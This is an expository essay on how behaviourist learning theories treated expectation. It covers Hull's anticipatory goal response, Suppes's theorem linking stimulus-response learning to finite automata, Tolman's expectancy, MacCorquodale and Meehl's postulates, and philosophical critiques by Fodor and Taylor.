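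Hunger is present when the rat eats, so hunger becomes linked to eating, including the detachable part. But the rat is also hungry in the starting box and along the stem of the maze, and there too its hunger begins to produce *r*<sub>G</sub>. The sights and smells of the maze can come to do the same, as UTEP's *Clark Hull*, a teaching page from the University of Texas at El Paso, explains. Salivating and chewing produce sensations, which Hull wrote *s*<sub>G</sub>. The rat therefore arrives at the junction with the feel of anticipatory eating already in its mouth. If it turns right, food follows, and the food strengthens the link between *s*<sub>G</sub> and turning right. If it turns left, nothing strengthens the link between *s*<sub>G</sub> and turning left. After enough trials the whole sequence runs like this:

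hunger and maze cues → *r*<sub>G</sub> → *s*<sub>G</sub> → right turn → food → *R*<sub>G</sub>

Every arrow except the one from the turn to the food is either an S-R link or the ordinary effect of a movement on the senses. Yet the sequence includes something that stands in for the food before the rat gets there. Hull therefore said that an animal anticipates a state of affairs when part of the response that belongs to that state is active throughout the behaviour leading to it. He believed he had found "the physical basis of expectation, of intent, of purpose, and of guiding ideas".

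### What the extra response explains

The mechanism isn't needed to explain how a rat learns a maze this simple. The sight of the junction could become linked directly to turning right, and the rat would get its food without chewing on the way. Hull needed *r*<sub>G</sub> for cases in which an animal has more than one way to reach the same goal.

Suppose a rat has learned two routes from one starting point to the same food and prefers the shorter. The same *s*<sub>G</sub> has accompanied both routes, so it is linked to the first move of each. If the experimenter blocks the shorter route, the tendency to take it weakens with each failure, and *s*<sub>G</sub> then produces the first move of the longer one. Hull defines striving as varied behaviour of this kind, which *r*<sub>G</sub> directs to the same end.

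In Hull's last theorem, the rat is in a new place and has reached the food a few times by movements like those of the shorter route. The new surroundings come to produce *r*<sub>G</sub>, because hunger and food have been present there too. *s*<sub>G</sub> is already linked, from the old place, to the opening move of the longer route. If the experimenter blocks the way, the rat should therefore switch to the longer route. A direct link between the new surroundings and a movement could not produce the switch, because the rat has never made that movement there. Hull called the switch a low but genuine form of insight.

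The anticipatory response cannot control behaviour alone, though. A cue that is present throughout a sequence becomes linked to every act in it, and Hull thought the links might be stronger for acts closer to the goal. In an example from 1930, a persisting cue such as hunger is linked to the second, third, fourth and fifth acts of a sequence with strengths of 2, 3, 4 and 5. The feel of having just made the first act adds 2 to the second. The totals are 4, 3, 4 and 5, so the animal skips straight to the fifth act. Hull welcomed this result as an explanation of how useless steps drop out. Someone who has just worked out 49 × 67 on paper can answer "3283" at once when asked again. But *s*<sub>G</sub> is also a persisting cue, and a rat cannot skip a corridor. If *s*<sub>G</sub> alone controlled its movements in a long maze, it would try to make the last turn at the first junction, so the cues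 at each junction have to be strong enough to keep the turns in order.

Hull also tried to explain disappointment. In 1928, O. L. Tinklepaugh had reported that when monkeys solved a problem expecting one food and found another that he had secretly substituted, they tended to refuse it, even though they normally accepted it. In Hull's derivation, *r*<sub>G</sub> and the rest of the sequence lead up to the response that belongs to the original food. The animal cannot make that response to the substitute, so it experiences frustration. This weakens the blocked response and, temporarily, any other tendency active at the time, including the tendency to eat the substitute. If that tendency was only just strong enough to produce eating, it now falls below the threshold and the monkey refuses the food.

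The conclusion depends on that last condition, which Hull simply assumed. He could explain why a monkey refuses a food it barely likes, but by his account it should still eat a food it likes very much, despite the frustration. His account still improves on Thorndike's links and on a stored value alone, because neither explains why an animal would react to an equally good substitute.

The same mechanism also gives a prediction for the experiment with the rat and the spoiled sucrose, which was done long after Hull. When the rat eats the sucrose before falling ill, its eating includes *r*<sub>G</sub>, the detachable part, so the feel of that response, *s*<sub>G</sub>, can become linked to gagging and to pushing the food away. In the test, the sight of the lever still produces *r*<sub>G</sub>, but *s*<sub>G</sub> now produces rejection as well as pressing, and the rejection interferes with the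 pressing. The rat should therefore press less from the first minute.

A drop in pressing would therefore refute a bare S-R link but not Hull's theory. (His followers used similar chains to explain latent learning.) However, Hull's explanation of the drop requires *r*<sub>G</sub> to differ from food to food. If a rat salivates and chews the same way for sucrose and for grain, then making it ill after sucrose should reduce its work for grain as much as its work for sucrose. On Hull's theory, an animal's expectations of different outcomes can differ only as much as its anticipatory responses do.

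### Looking for the response in the body

Most people have felt something like *r*<sub>G</sub>. Timms (2018), in *In praise of dead behaviourists*, gives the example of feeling hungrier as one moves up the queue at a food counter. The experience fits Hull's theory, but it does not show that mouth movements keep anyone in the queue. To guide behaviour, those movements would have to occur before it.

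Salivation is the easiest part of eating to measure, and its timing counted against Hull's theory. In 1964 Gaylord Ellison and Jerzy Konorski reported an experiment in which dogs had to press a panel a set number of times during one signal. The presses turned on a different signal, and food came several seconds later. The dogs salivated little while pressing, then salivated without pressing while they waited for food. If the feel of salivating had been the cue for pressing, the two should have occurred together. A supporter of Hull could reply that some other part of eating, perhaps a slight jaw movement, had accompanied the presses. That would reconcile the theory with this experiment, but it would mean giving up salivation as the cue, and salivation was the only component anyone had measured.

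Experiments with curare tested whether the internal response could be a muscle movement. Curare blocks the signals by which nerves make muscles contract, so a paralysed animal cannot chew, flinch or run. In work published in 1962, Richard Solomon and Lucille Turner first taught dogs to press a panel at a visual signal to avoid a shock. They then paralysed the dogs and played them two tones, only one of which was followed by shock. After the dogs had recovered, the tone that had come before shock made them press the panel, and the other tone generally did not. The dogs had learned what the tones signalled while unable to make the movements whose feel the learning was supposed to depend on.

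Curare leaves the glands and heart working, so a racing heart could still have served as the internal cue. The experiment also used shock rather than food. Neither result rules out every bodily response, but together they leave few plausible candidates, since salivation comes at the wrong time and muscular movement seems unnecessary.

In 1930, Hull had already described what he called pure stimulus acts, whose only use is to provide the cue for another act. For example, people asked which finger they use to button a coat will often go through the motions in miniature until they reach the answer. Because such acts don't have to move anything, Hull expected them to shrink. He cited Thorndike's observation that cats released from a box for licking themselves came to give only a vestige of a lick. In a footnote, he considered it conceivable, but hardly probable, that a pure stimulus act might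 shrink to nothing and leave only a "neural vestige" to serve as the cue.

Many later theorists took up the improbable alternative and wrote of mediating responses, which occur unobserved inside the learner and produce stimuli that help cause observable behaviour. A mediating response in the brain does not have to produce saliva or move the jaw, so the experiments on salivation and curare no longer count against it.

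Calling an unobserved event in the brain a response can still commit a theory to the claim that the event obeys the laws of learned responses. It should grow with reinforcement, die out when reinforcement stops, and spread to similar stimuli. Such an event can also deserve a place in a theory for the reason Neal Miller gave for thirst, that it links many causes to many effects. But under Hull's original proposal, experimenters also knew where to look for an expectation and how to measure it separately from the behaviour it was supposed to explain. A response in the brain that nobody can identify independently lacks that advantage, and it is hard to distinguish from the expectancy that Tolman attributed to his rats.

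### Whether part of a response stands for its object

Even a perfectly timed *r*<sub>G</sub> might fail to be an expectation *of food*. The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised this difficulty about language. Charles Osgood and others had extended Hull's mechanism to the meanings of words. On their theory, the word "spider" means what it does because it produces, inside the hearer, part of the response that spiders produce. Fodor (1965), in *Could meaning be an rm?*, objected that a part of someone's response to an object does not thereby stand for the object. (The *r*<sub>m</sub> of his title is the mediating response.)

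Shivering is part of the response to a cold wind, but a person who shivers with a fever is not thinking of the wind. Salivation raises a further problem. It is part of a dog's response to meat, to bread and to acid on the tongue, so if a bell makes the dog salivate, it is unclear which of these the salivation stands for.

One could try to remove the ambiguity by giving every object its own mediating response. Fodor argued that each inner response would then correspond one to one with an overt response, so the theory would be an ordinary S-R theory with some responses hidden. It would face all the objections that had led people to add inner responses. Osgood answered that a mediating response is a bundle of components. Many objects can share any one component, but each object has its own combination, much as words share letters. This explains how a limited stock of inner responses could distinguish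 a large number of objects, but not why a combination that reliably occurs with spiders is *about* spiders.

Hull's supporters could argue that *r*<sub>G</sub> stands for food because of what it does. Signs of food produce it, it helps to produce behaviour that leads to food, and the animal shows frustration when something else turns up. These facts give some reason to accept the claim, but they would give the same reason if the inner event were nothing like eating. Hull's central idea, that the anticipation is a *piece* of the response to the goal, would then contribute nothing to its meaning. That idea also leaves no clear place for error, since salivating on the way to an empty dish is not enough to make a rat mistaken.

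### Suppes's theorem

In 1959 the linguist Noam Chomsky published a hostile review of Skinner's book on language, and many linguists came to believe that S-R theories could not explain language learning even in principle. Suppes (1969) answered them with a mathematical proof in *Stimulus-Response Theory of Finite Automata*. He wanted to show that the basic ideas of S-R theory are richer than their critics supposed, but he did not claim that children learn language the way his proof describes.

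A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a finite number of internal states. It receives one input at a time from a finite list, which mathematicians call its alphabet. The present state and the input together determine the next state, according to a rule

*M*(present state, input) = next state.

A finite automaton starts in a fixed state, and some of its states count as final. It accepts a series of inputs if the series leaves it in a final state. It is connected if inputs can take it from the starting state to any other state. Suppes proved that, for any connected finite automaton, there is an S-R model that with enough training comes to match it state for state and input for input.

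In his model of learning, the learner responds to a stimulus on each trial, and the experimenter then reinforces the correct response, whether or not the learner gave it. With a fixed probability *c*, the stimulus becomes linked to that response. The learner gives the linked response if the stimulus has one and guesses otherwise.

Suppes had to find something in this model that could serve as the automaton's internal state. He first tried the learner's whole set of links. That failed because the links correspond to the machine's rule, and a learner with different links is a different machine. He then used the learner's responses as the states. The learner's last response and the next stimulus together determine its next response.

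To illustrate, he proposed a maze in which every junction offers a left and a right turn and displays either a black or a white card. The correct turn depends on the card and on the turn that the rat made last:

| Last turn | Card | Correct turn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left | Black | Left |
| Left | White | Right |
| Right | Black | Right |
| Right | White | Left |

After a left turn, black means left and white means right, and after a right turn the meanings reverse. Suppose the rat has just turned left and the next five cards are white, black, black, white, white. The correct turns are right, right, right, left, right. A rat that has learned the four rows can keep turning correctly through a maze of any length.

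Links from the cards alone cannot produce this behaviour. Suppose *c* is 1, so that a card always becomes linked to the turn that was correct on the latest trial. The rat has just turned left, meets a white card and happens to turn right, which is correct. White is now linked to turning right. The next card is also white, so the rat turns right again, but the correct turn is now left. White becomes linked to left, and on the third white card the rat turns left, which is correct. On the fourth it turns left again, which is wrong. In a run of white cards, the rat will be wrong on every second trial, however long the training lasts.

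Suppes solved the problem by treating the last turn as part of the stimulus. The rat learns a response to each *combination* of last turn and card, and because each combination always has the same correct response, the links between stimulus and response can stabilize. He thought it psychologically more realistic to say that each turn produces its own stimulus, such as the feel of having turned left, which combines with the card. The idea comes directly from Hull, in whose postulates each response also produces an internal stimulus. In Hull's maze, the stimulus that helps determine the turn is the feel of an early eating movement, rather than the feel of the previous turn as in Suppes's.

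In the proof that learning must eventually succeed, *p* responses and *m* stimuli give *mp* combinations to learn, plus one signal that returns the learner to the starting state. The learner never acquires a wrong link, because the experimenter always reinforces the correct response, and it never loses a right one. Since the automaton is connected, some short series of stimuli and responses leads from the starting signal to any combination not yet learned. Suppes assumed that each stimulus always has some chance of appearing and that the learner has some chance of guessing each response, so in every sufficiently long block of trials, the chance of learning something new is at least some fixed number ε greater than zero. The chance of learning nothing in *k* such blocks is at most (1 − ε)<sup>*k*</sup>, which shrinks towards zero as *k* grows, so the learner will eventually learn every combination.

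Suppes's colleagues disagreed about whether a rat could learn the two-state maze, but most were confident that pigeons could learn a task of this kind. Phoebe Diebold and Ebbe Ebbesen had already trained two pigeons, which made errors on well under 1 per cent of responses in runs of several hundred.

Those figures are less impressive than they sound, because the experimenters gave the birds an external stimulus that showed which response they had last made. A pigeon in this arrangement faces four different displays and needs to learn one response to each, without having to remember what it last did. The birds behaved as a two-state automaton does, but the apparatus stored the state.

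### Arbib, Nelson and the unobserved response

The computer scientist Michael Arbib published a critical note in the same year. In his reply, *Stimulus-Response Theory of Automata and TOTE Hierarchies*, Suppes (1969) conceded that an external reminder was too narrow a device for language or arithmetic. For the general case, he appealed to traces of past stimuli and to the mediating responses of Hull's successors. Arbib had worried that a learner's senses would be overloaded by carrying a complete record of its own progress as well as information about the world. Suppes answered that nobody had shown this to be a problem.

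Arbib also doubted that any animal would have time to learn so many separate links. His example was a system of eight components with four states each, which has 4<sup>8</sup>, or 65,536, states. Even with two possible inputs, Suppes's method would require more than 131,000 links, each learned through its own reinforcement. If the components worked independently and the animal could learn them one at a time, 8 × 4 × 2 = 64 links would be enough. A theory of complex learning therefore has to explain how a learner divides a task into parts, which the theorem does not address.

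Suppes agreed that the number of states was a fundamental problem, but he denied that Arbib had shown any real mental task to require so many. He pointed out that a hundred coin tosses have 2<sup>100</sup> possible outcomes, yet anyone can perform the tosses. Adding two numbers in columns takes only two states, one for carrying and one for not carrying. In a closing comment, Arbib joked that he was charmed to see S-R theorists accept an enormous number of conditioning states just to avoid positing a few internal ones. The joke is a little unfair, since most of those conditioning states are possible stages of learning that the learner never passes through. Suppes's analysis of the two-state maze has 64 conditioning states, but the rat needs only five links.

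Suppes and Arbib also disagreed about purpose. In 1960 George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram had attacked S-R psychology and proposed that plans consist of cycles of testing and acting, as when a carpenter looks at a nail, hammers it, looks again and stops. They called the cycle a TOTE, for "test-operate-test-exit". Suppes argued that any hierarchy of these cycles is a finite automaton, and that his theorem therefore reduces one well-defined sense of "intention", "plan" and "purpose" to S-R learning. Arbib replied that the proof covers only simple hierarchies that satisfy certain conditions.

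A deeper difficulty is that the internal state may not be an observable response, as Suppes's own example of column addition shows. To add 47 and 15, a child adds 7 and 5, writes 2 and carries 1. To add 42 and 10, the child adds 2 and 0, writes 2 and carries nothing. In both problems the child has just written 2 and the next digits are 4 and 1, but the next digit to write is 6 in the first problem and 5 in the second. The written digit and the next stimulus don't determine the correct response, so the written digit cannot be the internal state. The carry can be, but the child may not say it aloud. Suppes observed that most teachers have beginners do so, which turns the state back into a response that others can hear.

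The automata in Suppes's theorem are acceptors, which only sort series of inputs into those they accept and those they don't. Transducers produce an output at each step, and the output need not reveal the state. Nelson (1975) argued in *Behaviorism, finite automata, and stimulus response theory* that S-R models adequate for acceptors are not adequate for transducers in general. He added that someone could know all of a transducer's rules and still be unable to predict its behaviour without either its entire history or indirect evidence of its present state. For example, an observer who comes in halfway through an addition knows how to add but can't tell whether to write 5 or 6 without knowing whether a 1 was carried. As Skinner maintained, a complete history would do in place of the inner state, but an observer rarely has one.

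Suppes (1975), in *From Behaviorism to Neobehaviorism*, conceded that he had moved too quickly from internal states to outputs. But he thought the main limitation of his theorem was its assumption that the experimenter reinforces the correct response at every step, which is impossible when the responses can't be observed. He therefore described a new model, developed with his student William Rottmayer. The learner examines a display, such as a line drawing, makes a series of unobserved responses to its parts, and finally says "yes" or "no". It then finds out only whether the answer was right. After a right answer, each new stimulus met along the way may become linked to whatever unobserved response the learner made to it. After a wrong answer, existing links along the way may dissolve.

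With enough training, such a model can learn to recognise any class of displays that a finite automaton can recognise. But this result is weaker than the previous one, because it guarantees only that the learner's answers will match the automaton's. Suppose the task is to say whether a display includes an even number of white cards. One learner could keep track of odd and even, which takes two states. Another could count 0, 1, 2, 3 and start again at 0, which takes four. Both would always give the same answers, so either would satisfy the theorem.

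Suppes added that it was a matter of terminology whether to call the unobserved steps responses or internal states. Replacing "response" with "state" for everything except the final answer would leave every axiom the same. He kept "response" to preserve the behaviourist flavour, though he also described behaviourism as a room with space for "a dazzling array of mental furniture". Hull had identified expectation with a kind of response that an experimenter might observe as it occurred, but by 1975 calling an inner state a response was compatible with everything a believer in inner states would want to say.

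Suppes acknowledged that proving learning will eventually succeed means little. He compared such a proof to the theory of computable functions, which establishes what computers could in principle calculate but answers few of the questions people have about actual computers. An adequate theory would predict roughly when a learner makes its last error. If the predicted number of trials were many times what people need, the theory would not yet explain human learning.

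### Memory or expectation

The two-state maze is a simple case for considering whether an S-R learner that matches an automaton expects anything. A black card tells the rat to repeat its last turn, and a white card tells it to switch. If the rat starts from a left turn and makes no errors, its last turn will have been left if it has passed an even number of white cards and right if it has passed an odd number, no matter how many cards it has seen in total.

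The state does have a connection with the future, since two histories belong to the same state when every further series of cards would call for the same turns after both. But this connection concerns what the rat should *do* if a black or a white card appears, which is not an expectation about what will happen. The state is a record of the past, completely described by "an odd number of white cards so far". It does not predict which card will appear, and the experimenter could shuffle the upcoming cards without affecting it. Nor does it specify what a correct turn will bring. The table would be the same for a rat that worked for sucrose, for water or to avoid a shock.

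It is harder to decide whether a state is a memory or an expectation when past events reliably predict future ones. Imagine a bell that rings at intervals, with food after every second ring. An automaton that switches between two states at each ring will be in the same state just before every ring that brings food. One observer might say that it remembers an odd number of rings, and another that it expects food at the next one. Both are describing the same state, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either description. The second would be better if the state also affected behavior when the food failed to come, or when the animal no longer wanted it.

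In principle, an automaton can pass that test too. It could have one state for "sucrose is good" and another for "sucrose is bad", with illness after sucrose moving it from the first to the second. When the lever appears, the automaton presses it in the first state and does something else in the second. This automaton is finite and connected, so by Suppes's theorem, some S-R model will come to behave exactly as it does.

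But the model will do so only after training on every combination, including the lever with the bad state. The experimenter would have to show the rat the lever after making sucrose repellent, then reinforce a response other than pressing. The rat in the spoiled-sucrose experiment has had no such training, and Suppes's model predicts a guess for any combination the rat has never encountered. A learner that had to acquire the whole table by training could eventually learn all the right behaviour and still fail the first test, which is the only one that distinguishes expecting sucrose from having learned what to do.

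Hull's theory does better here, despite its trouble with salivation. Two links that the rat learned in different places operate together for the first time at the test, so the rat holds back without having been trained to.

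## Treating expectation as knowledge of consequences

Hull explained foresight by habits that an animal learns separately and that later operate together. Edward Tolman explained it more directly, saying that the rat holds back from the lever because it knows what pressing leads to. Ritchie (1964), in *Edward Chace Tolman*, credits him as the first to see that psychologists can't understand animal behaviour unless they can study purpose and knowledge by experiment. Ritchie had worked with Tolman, so this may be generous, but Tolman did set out to define "knows" in terms an experimenter can use.

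### Tolman's expectancy

An expectancy, in Tolman's sense, relates a situation (the sign), an act (the behaviour-route) and the event that the act leads to (the significate). For a rat in a lever box, the sight of the lever is the sign, pressing it is the behaviour-route and sucrose is the significate. The animal can acquire an expectancy just by going through the sequence, without a reward, which is why latent learning mattered so much to Tolman. As Tolman told Guthrie, having an expectancy requires neither words nor consciousness.

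This still doesn't separate the theory from its rivals, as Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish admitted in 1946 in *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*. They wrote out the definition of expecting food at a location L that earlier accounts of the theory had implied: a hungry rat that has trained on path P, when placed on P, expects food at L if and only if it runs down P. By this definition, an expectation is just a tendency to run down the path the rat was trained on. The two sides would differ only in whether they called it a "response tendency" or an "expectation".

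Their new definition added an obstacle. Someone blocks path P and offers the rat several other paths, one of which points directly to L. Under these conditions, the rat expects food at L if and only if it takes that path. A link between path P and running down it cannot explain the choice, because the rat has never run down the new path. (Both definitions apply only when their conditions hold, so neither classifies a rat that has just eaten.)

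Tolman and colleagues pointed out that a definition can't be false but may not apply to anything, so they tested whether rats met their definition of expectation. They trained 56 rats to cross a round table, go through an alley, turn left, then right, then right again, and run five feet to a food-box with a lamp behind it. Each rat made the trip five times. On the test day, the experimenters blocked the alley, removed the food-box and arranged twelve six-foot paths around the table at ten-degree intervals, along with a few shorter ones. Of the 53 rats that chose a path, 19 took the one that ended four inches from the old entrance to the food-box. If the rats had spread evenly over the twelve paths, four or five would have taken each. Only 9 per cent took the two paths closest to the original route, although a habit of running that way should have led them there.

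Another possible explanation is that the rats simply ran towards the lamp, as they had at the end of every training run. Tolman and colleagues answered that the lamp was a landmark, which the rats now saw from a new angle. They added that if a similar view of the lamp had been enough to attract rats, the paths on either side should have drawn more than five rats between them. That argument is evidence against a habit tied to one view of the lamp. It is weaker against the possibility that the rats had learned to head for the lamp from wherever they stood, because they could well have picked the same path. Moving the lamp on the test day would have helped to separate the two explanations.

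The definition has the same weakness as the experiment, because a rat that chased the lamp down the right path would count as expecting food. Tolman and colleagues saw that no single response is enough to define expectation. Someone who believes a sign saying there is bread in the kitchen expects bread to be there, but no particular behaviour always goes with that expectation, and a person who isn't hungry may do nothing. They kept the word "expectation" because they thought their rats' behaviour resembled such human uses of signs, but they needed a theory that connected expectation to many kinds of experience and behaviour.

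### MacCorquodale and Meehl's postulates

Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl, psychologists at the University of Minnesota, offered such a theory in a short paper in 1953 and a long chapter on Tolman in 1954. They weren't disciples of Tolman, and *All Publications of Paul E. Meehl* lists their 1951 paper on failing to reproduce the Blodgett effect, the original demonstration of latent learning.

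They wrote an expectancy as (*S*<sub>1</sub>*R*<sub>1</sub>*S*<sub>2</sub>), where *S*<sub>1</sub> is the situation, *R*<sub>1</sub> the act and *S*<sub>2</sub> the event that follows. Each expectancy has a strength, which rises whenever the three occur in close succession, though by less each time. It levels off at a level set by how reliable the sequence is. If sucrose follows half of all presses, the strength can't settle above one half, and a delay between the press and the sucrose keeps it lower still. If sucrose has always followed pressing and then stops, the expectancy weakens. The event doesn't have to be a reward. A rat can learn that a corridor leads to a white box it has no use for, although it learns faster when the event is something it wants or wants to avoid.

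Another postulate covers what MacCorquodale and Meehl called inference. Suppose the rat has learned that the corridor leads to the white box, and the experimenter then carries the rat there and feeds it. According to the postulate, the rat begins to expect that going down the corridor will lead to food, even though it has never found food that way.

Value enters separately. Each event has a valence, *V*, which measures how much the animal wants it at the moment. For things the animal likes,

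*V* = *D* × *C*,

where *D* is the present need, which grows with the time since the animal last had its fill, and *C* is the cathexis, a lasting attachment to that kind of event. A rule for action then combines valence with expectancy. The tendency to do *R*<sub>1</sub> in the presence of *S*<sub>1</sub> depends on their product:

tendency = strength of (*S*<sub>1</sub>*R*<sub>1</sub>*S*<sub>2</sub>) × *V*(*S*<sub>2</sub>)

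Invented numbers can illustrate the spoiled sucrose example. Suppose that after training the expectancy has a strength of 0.8, the need is 2 and the cathexis of sucrose is 5. The valence is then 2 × 5 = 10, and the tendency to press is 0.8 × 10 = 8. If the rat eats its fill, the need and the tendency both drop to nearly zero, but the expectancy stays at 0.8. If illness follows sucrose instead, sucrose acquires a negative valence, say −5, and the tendency becomes 0.8 × −5 = −4. The rat should then avoid pressing from the first minute of the test, although nothing bad has happened to it at the lever. By the inference postulate, the rat may also avoid pressing because sucrose led to illness and it now expects pressing to do the same.

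The theory also avoids a difficulty that Hull had with similar foods. If one lever gives sucrose and another gives grain, the two expectancies differ in *S*<sub>2</sub>, even if the rat chews and salivates in the same way for both. Spoiling the sucrose therefore reduces the rat's tendency to press the sucrose lever but not the grain lever, as long as the rat treats the two foods as different.

When an act has only one outcome and that outcome's value never changes, expectancy multiplied by value behaves much like the strength of a single S-R link. Ordinary training curves therefore can't settle the dispute.

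MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948), an earlier paper on unobserved terms in psychology, drew a distinction that bears on whether a behaviourist can accept a theory like this. It noted that Hull had treated "intervening variables" and "hypothetical entities" as roughly the same thing, and proposed to separate them. An intervening variable summarises relations among observable things and has no meaning beyond them. A hypothetical construct is supposed to exist in its own right, as a small movement or a brain event would, so investigators can look for it and fail to find it. Hull's *r*<sub>G</sub> was a hypothetical construct, which is why the experiments on salivation could count against it.

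A behaviourist can treat expectancy as an intervening variable. Its strength depends on how often and how reliably a sequence of events has occurred, and it affects how readily the animal acts, given how long ago the animal last ate and what has followed when it ate that food. An experimenter can record these events, times and actions without knowing what the animal is thinking or finding the expectancy in its brain. The theory can still be wrong, because its postulates together predict behaviour that may not occur.

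In a 1950 essay, reprinted in *Are Theories of Learning Necessary* (1999), Skinner objected that if we say an animal acts because it expects food, we then have to explain the expectancy instead of the behaviour. This is a good objection to anyone who leaves the expectancy unexplained, but most of MacCorquodale and Meehl's postulates concern how expectancies and values arise. Skinner could reply that the animal's history then provides the whole explanation, but their rule also gave a way for experiences in different places to combine, which his framework lacked.

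### A rat buried in thought

The best-known objection to Tolman's theory comes from Guthrie's *The Psychology of Learning* (1960; first published in 1935). Guthrie complained that Tolman was so concerned with the rat's mind that he forgot to predict what the rat would do. A rat at a junction may know that food lies to the right, but the theory doesn't predict that it will turn right. Guthrie's own principle avoids this gap because it links stimuli directly to movements.

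It was fair to complain that knowledge alone does not explain action, since two rats can have the same knowledge about the food, and one may run to it while the other goes to sleep. Even George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram took this objection seriously in *Images and Plans*, the opening chapter of the book that introduced the TOTE. They thought that Tolman and others had described how an animal pictures its world without explaining how the picture leads to action, and they proposed that plans fill this gap.

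The gap between expectation and action is easiest to see in a formal version of Tolman's theory. Lambert (1956), in *A Logical Analysis of Tolman's Theory of Learning*, treated demand, expectation, sensory reception and response tendency as basic, undefined ideas. Since expectation and response tendency are separate ideas, a statement about what the rat expects implies nothing about what it tends to do until some postulate connects them. Lambert showed that, with suitable postulates, the results of at least some latent learning experiments do follow from Tolman's theory, which other investigators had doubted.

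MacCorquodale and Meehl's rule is a postulate of this kind, and it meets Guthrie's objection as he stated it. Given an expectancy and a value, the rule yields a tendency to act. But it only relates these quantities. It doesn't describe the process that produces the tendency from the expectancy and value, or explain how the rat comes to evaluate pressing rather than one of the many other things it might do.

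The associative-cybernetic model, which Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine developed in the early 1990s, describes how the thought of an outcome can affect whether an animal acts. Suppose a rat sees a lever, and an ordinary S-R link produces a weak inclination to press it. The inclination makes the rat think of pressing, which reminds it of the sucrose that used to follow. If the rat currently likes sucrose, the thought of it activates a reward system, which strengthens the inclination until the rat presses. If sucrose now disgusts the rat, the thought of it suppresses the inclination, and the rat does something else. The model is "cybernetic" because the thought of the outcome feeds back on the inclination that prompted it. Thorndike had considered and rejected a similar idea in 1931, in which the learner recalls what followed a response before and chooses accordingly.

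On this model, the rat begins with a slight inclination to move, and the thought of the outcome strengthens or checks it, so thought alone never has to produce movement. The model also explains why the rat considers pressing at all, since the lever already prompts it. But the rat will never evaluate an act that nothing in the situation prompts, however good its results would be. The feedback also isn't specific to one act, so if the rat is partly inclined both to press and to rear up, the thought of sucrose could encourage both. The model therefore works best if the rat considers one act at a time.

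A more familiar account is practical inference, in which the rat presses the lever because it wants sucrose and believes that pressing produces it. Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson defended this kind of explanation in 1990 and proposed behavioural criteria for using it. A rat with such a belief may behave differently from one with only an association. Suppose a clock delivers the sucrose and the rat happens to press shortly before each delivery. Thinking of pressing could come to remind the rat strongly of sucrose. But a rat that understood that the clock controlled delivery would have no reason to press, however much it wanted sucrose.

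Practical inference explains why pressing makes sense for the rat, but it doesn't fully answer Guthrie's objection. If the rat's conclusion that it should press is another thought, the rat could reach it and still not act. Aristotle avoided this problem by holding that the conclusion of practical reasoning is the action itself. Anyone who regards the conclusion as a thought still has to explain how it produces movement, and may need something much like MacCorquodale and Meehl's rule.

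All of these accounts go from the act to its outcome. Some theorists reverse the order, so that the thought of the outcome triggers the act. William James had made this doctrine popular, and Thorndike rejected it. While the rat learns to press, it often thinks of sucrose, so the thought of sucrose becomes linked to pressing. Later, hunger or the sight of the box brings sucrose to mind, and the rat presses. This is the simplest answer to Guthrie, because the thought directly causes the movement. An S-R theorist could even accept this account by treating the thought as another stimulus, much as Hull treated the feel of anticipatory eating.

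But the link from sucrose to pressing does not depend on whether the rat wants sucrose. A rat that thought of sucrose with disgust should still press, unless the disgust otherwise interferes. There is some evidence that such links exist and have this limitation. A signal for a particular food makes rats favour the act that used to earn it, and in 2004 Peter Holland reported that the signal kept this effect even after he had made the food unattractive. The thought of an outcome may therefore help to select an act, but the rat needs something more to hold back when it no longer wants the outcome.

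### Taylor on intentionality

The philosopher Charles Taylor thought that the idea of expectancy conflicted with the aim of S-R theorists, who wanted to explain behaviour without intentionality, the directedness of a mental state on something. An expectation is always an expectation *of* something, so Taylor argued in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964) that explaining what an animal does by what it expects brings intentionality back in.

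When the rats took the short-cut, the experimenters had already removed the food-box, so the rats were running towards food that wasn't there. A rat can expect food that isn't there, though it can't stand next to it. The object of an expectation also depends on how the animal conceives of it. The food had been near the lamp, and perhaps above a certain floorboard, but a rat can expect food near the lamp without expecting anything about floorboards. To explain why it ran there, we have to describe the room as the rat understood it. Taylor thought that such explanations are also essentially about goals. The animal acts as it does because, as it sees the situation, it must do so to reach the goal.

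Lambert's symbols have the same feature. He wrote *xDp* for "*x* demands a state of affairs *p*", where *p* stands for a whole sentence, such as "there is a white card". In the logic he borrowed from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, swapping one true sentence for another never changes the truth of a compound built with "and", "or" and "not", but it can change the truth of a sentence built with "demands". For example, "there is food in the box" and "there is dust on the lamp" may both be true, but the rat demands only the food.

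The formalizers had good replies. The expectancy is a present state of the rat, produced by food it found on earlier days, so expecting absent food requires no mysterious relation to something that doesn't exist. Experimenters can also find out how the rat conceives of what it expects. If its pellets are white and sweet, they can spoil its taste for other sweet foods, or for other white ones, and see which makes it press less. An expectancy can also be wrong. One with a strength of 0.8 is badly wrong if pressing no longer produces anything, and the resulting disappointments weaken it. Hull's *r*<sub>G</sub> had no comparable standard of correctness.

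These replies answer the objection that expectancy is too mysterious for an experimental science, but they don't remove its intentionality. In the rule for action, the theorist multiplies the strength of (*S*<sub>1</sub>*R*<sub>1</sub>*S*<sub>2</sub>) by the value of *S*<sub>2</sub>, and this works only because *S*<sub>2</sub> is the same event in both places. If we relabelled the expectancy "state 17", we would no longer know whether to multiply its strength by the value of sucrose or grain. What the state does depends on which event it is an expectation of, and this gives it a modest kind of directedness that a bare S-R link lacks.

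A formalizer could accept this and still claim to have explained directedness in other terms. State 17 is an expectation of sucrose because sucrose produced it and because changes in the rat's liking for sucrose alter the state's effects. Taylor would need a further argument to show that nothing is left to explain. He was right that expectancy theorists had stopped trying to do without intentionality, but it doesn't follow that they had given up explaining behaviour by ordinary causes.

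Taylor's argument is stronger when it concerns the range of things an animal might do. A rat that expects food at L might run there, or it might swim, climb or dig, depending on what is in the way. These acts all lead to L, but they needn't have any movements in common. The definition that Tolman and colleagues adopted relies on grouping acts by where they lead, because it counts taking whichever path points to L as the right response. MacCorquodale and Meehl's postulates avoid describing acts by their goals, since the rat acquires each expectancy by performing a particular act. But for that reason they don't predict the short-cut. None of the rats had ever run down that path, so according to the postulates none had an expectancy about where it would lead.

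To predict the short-cut, a formalizer would have to add a way for the rat to work out which new act would take it from its current position to the food. Taylor's argument doesn't show that a mechanism couldn't do this. But the mechanism would have to use information about where the food is, and Thorndike and Guthrie would not have recognised the result as an S-R theory.

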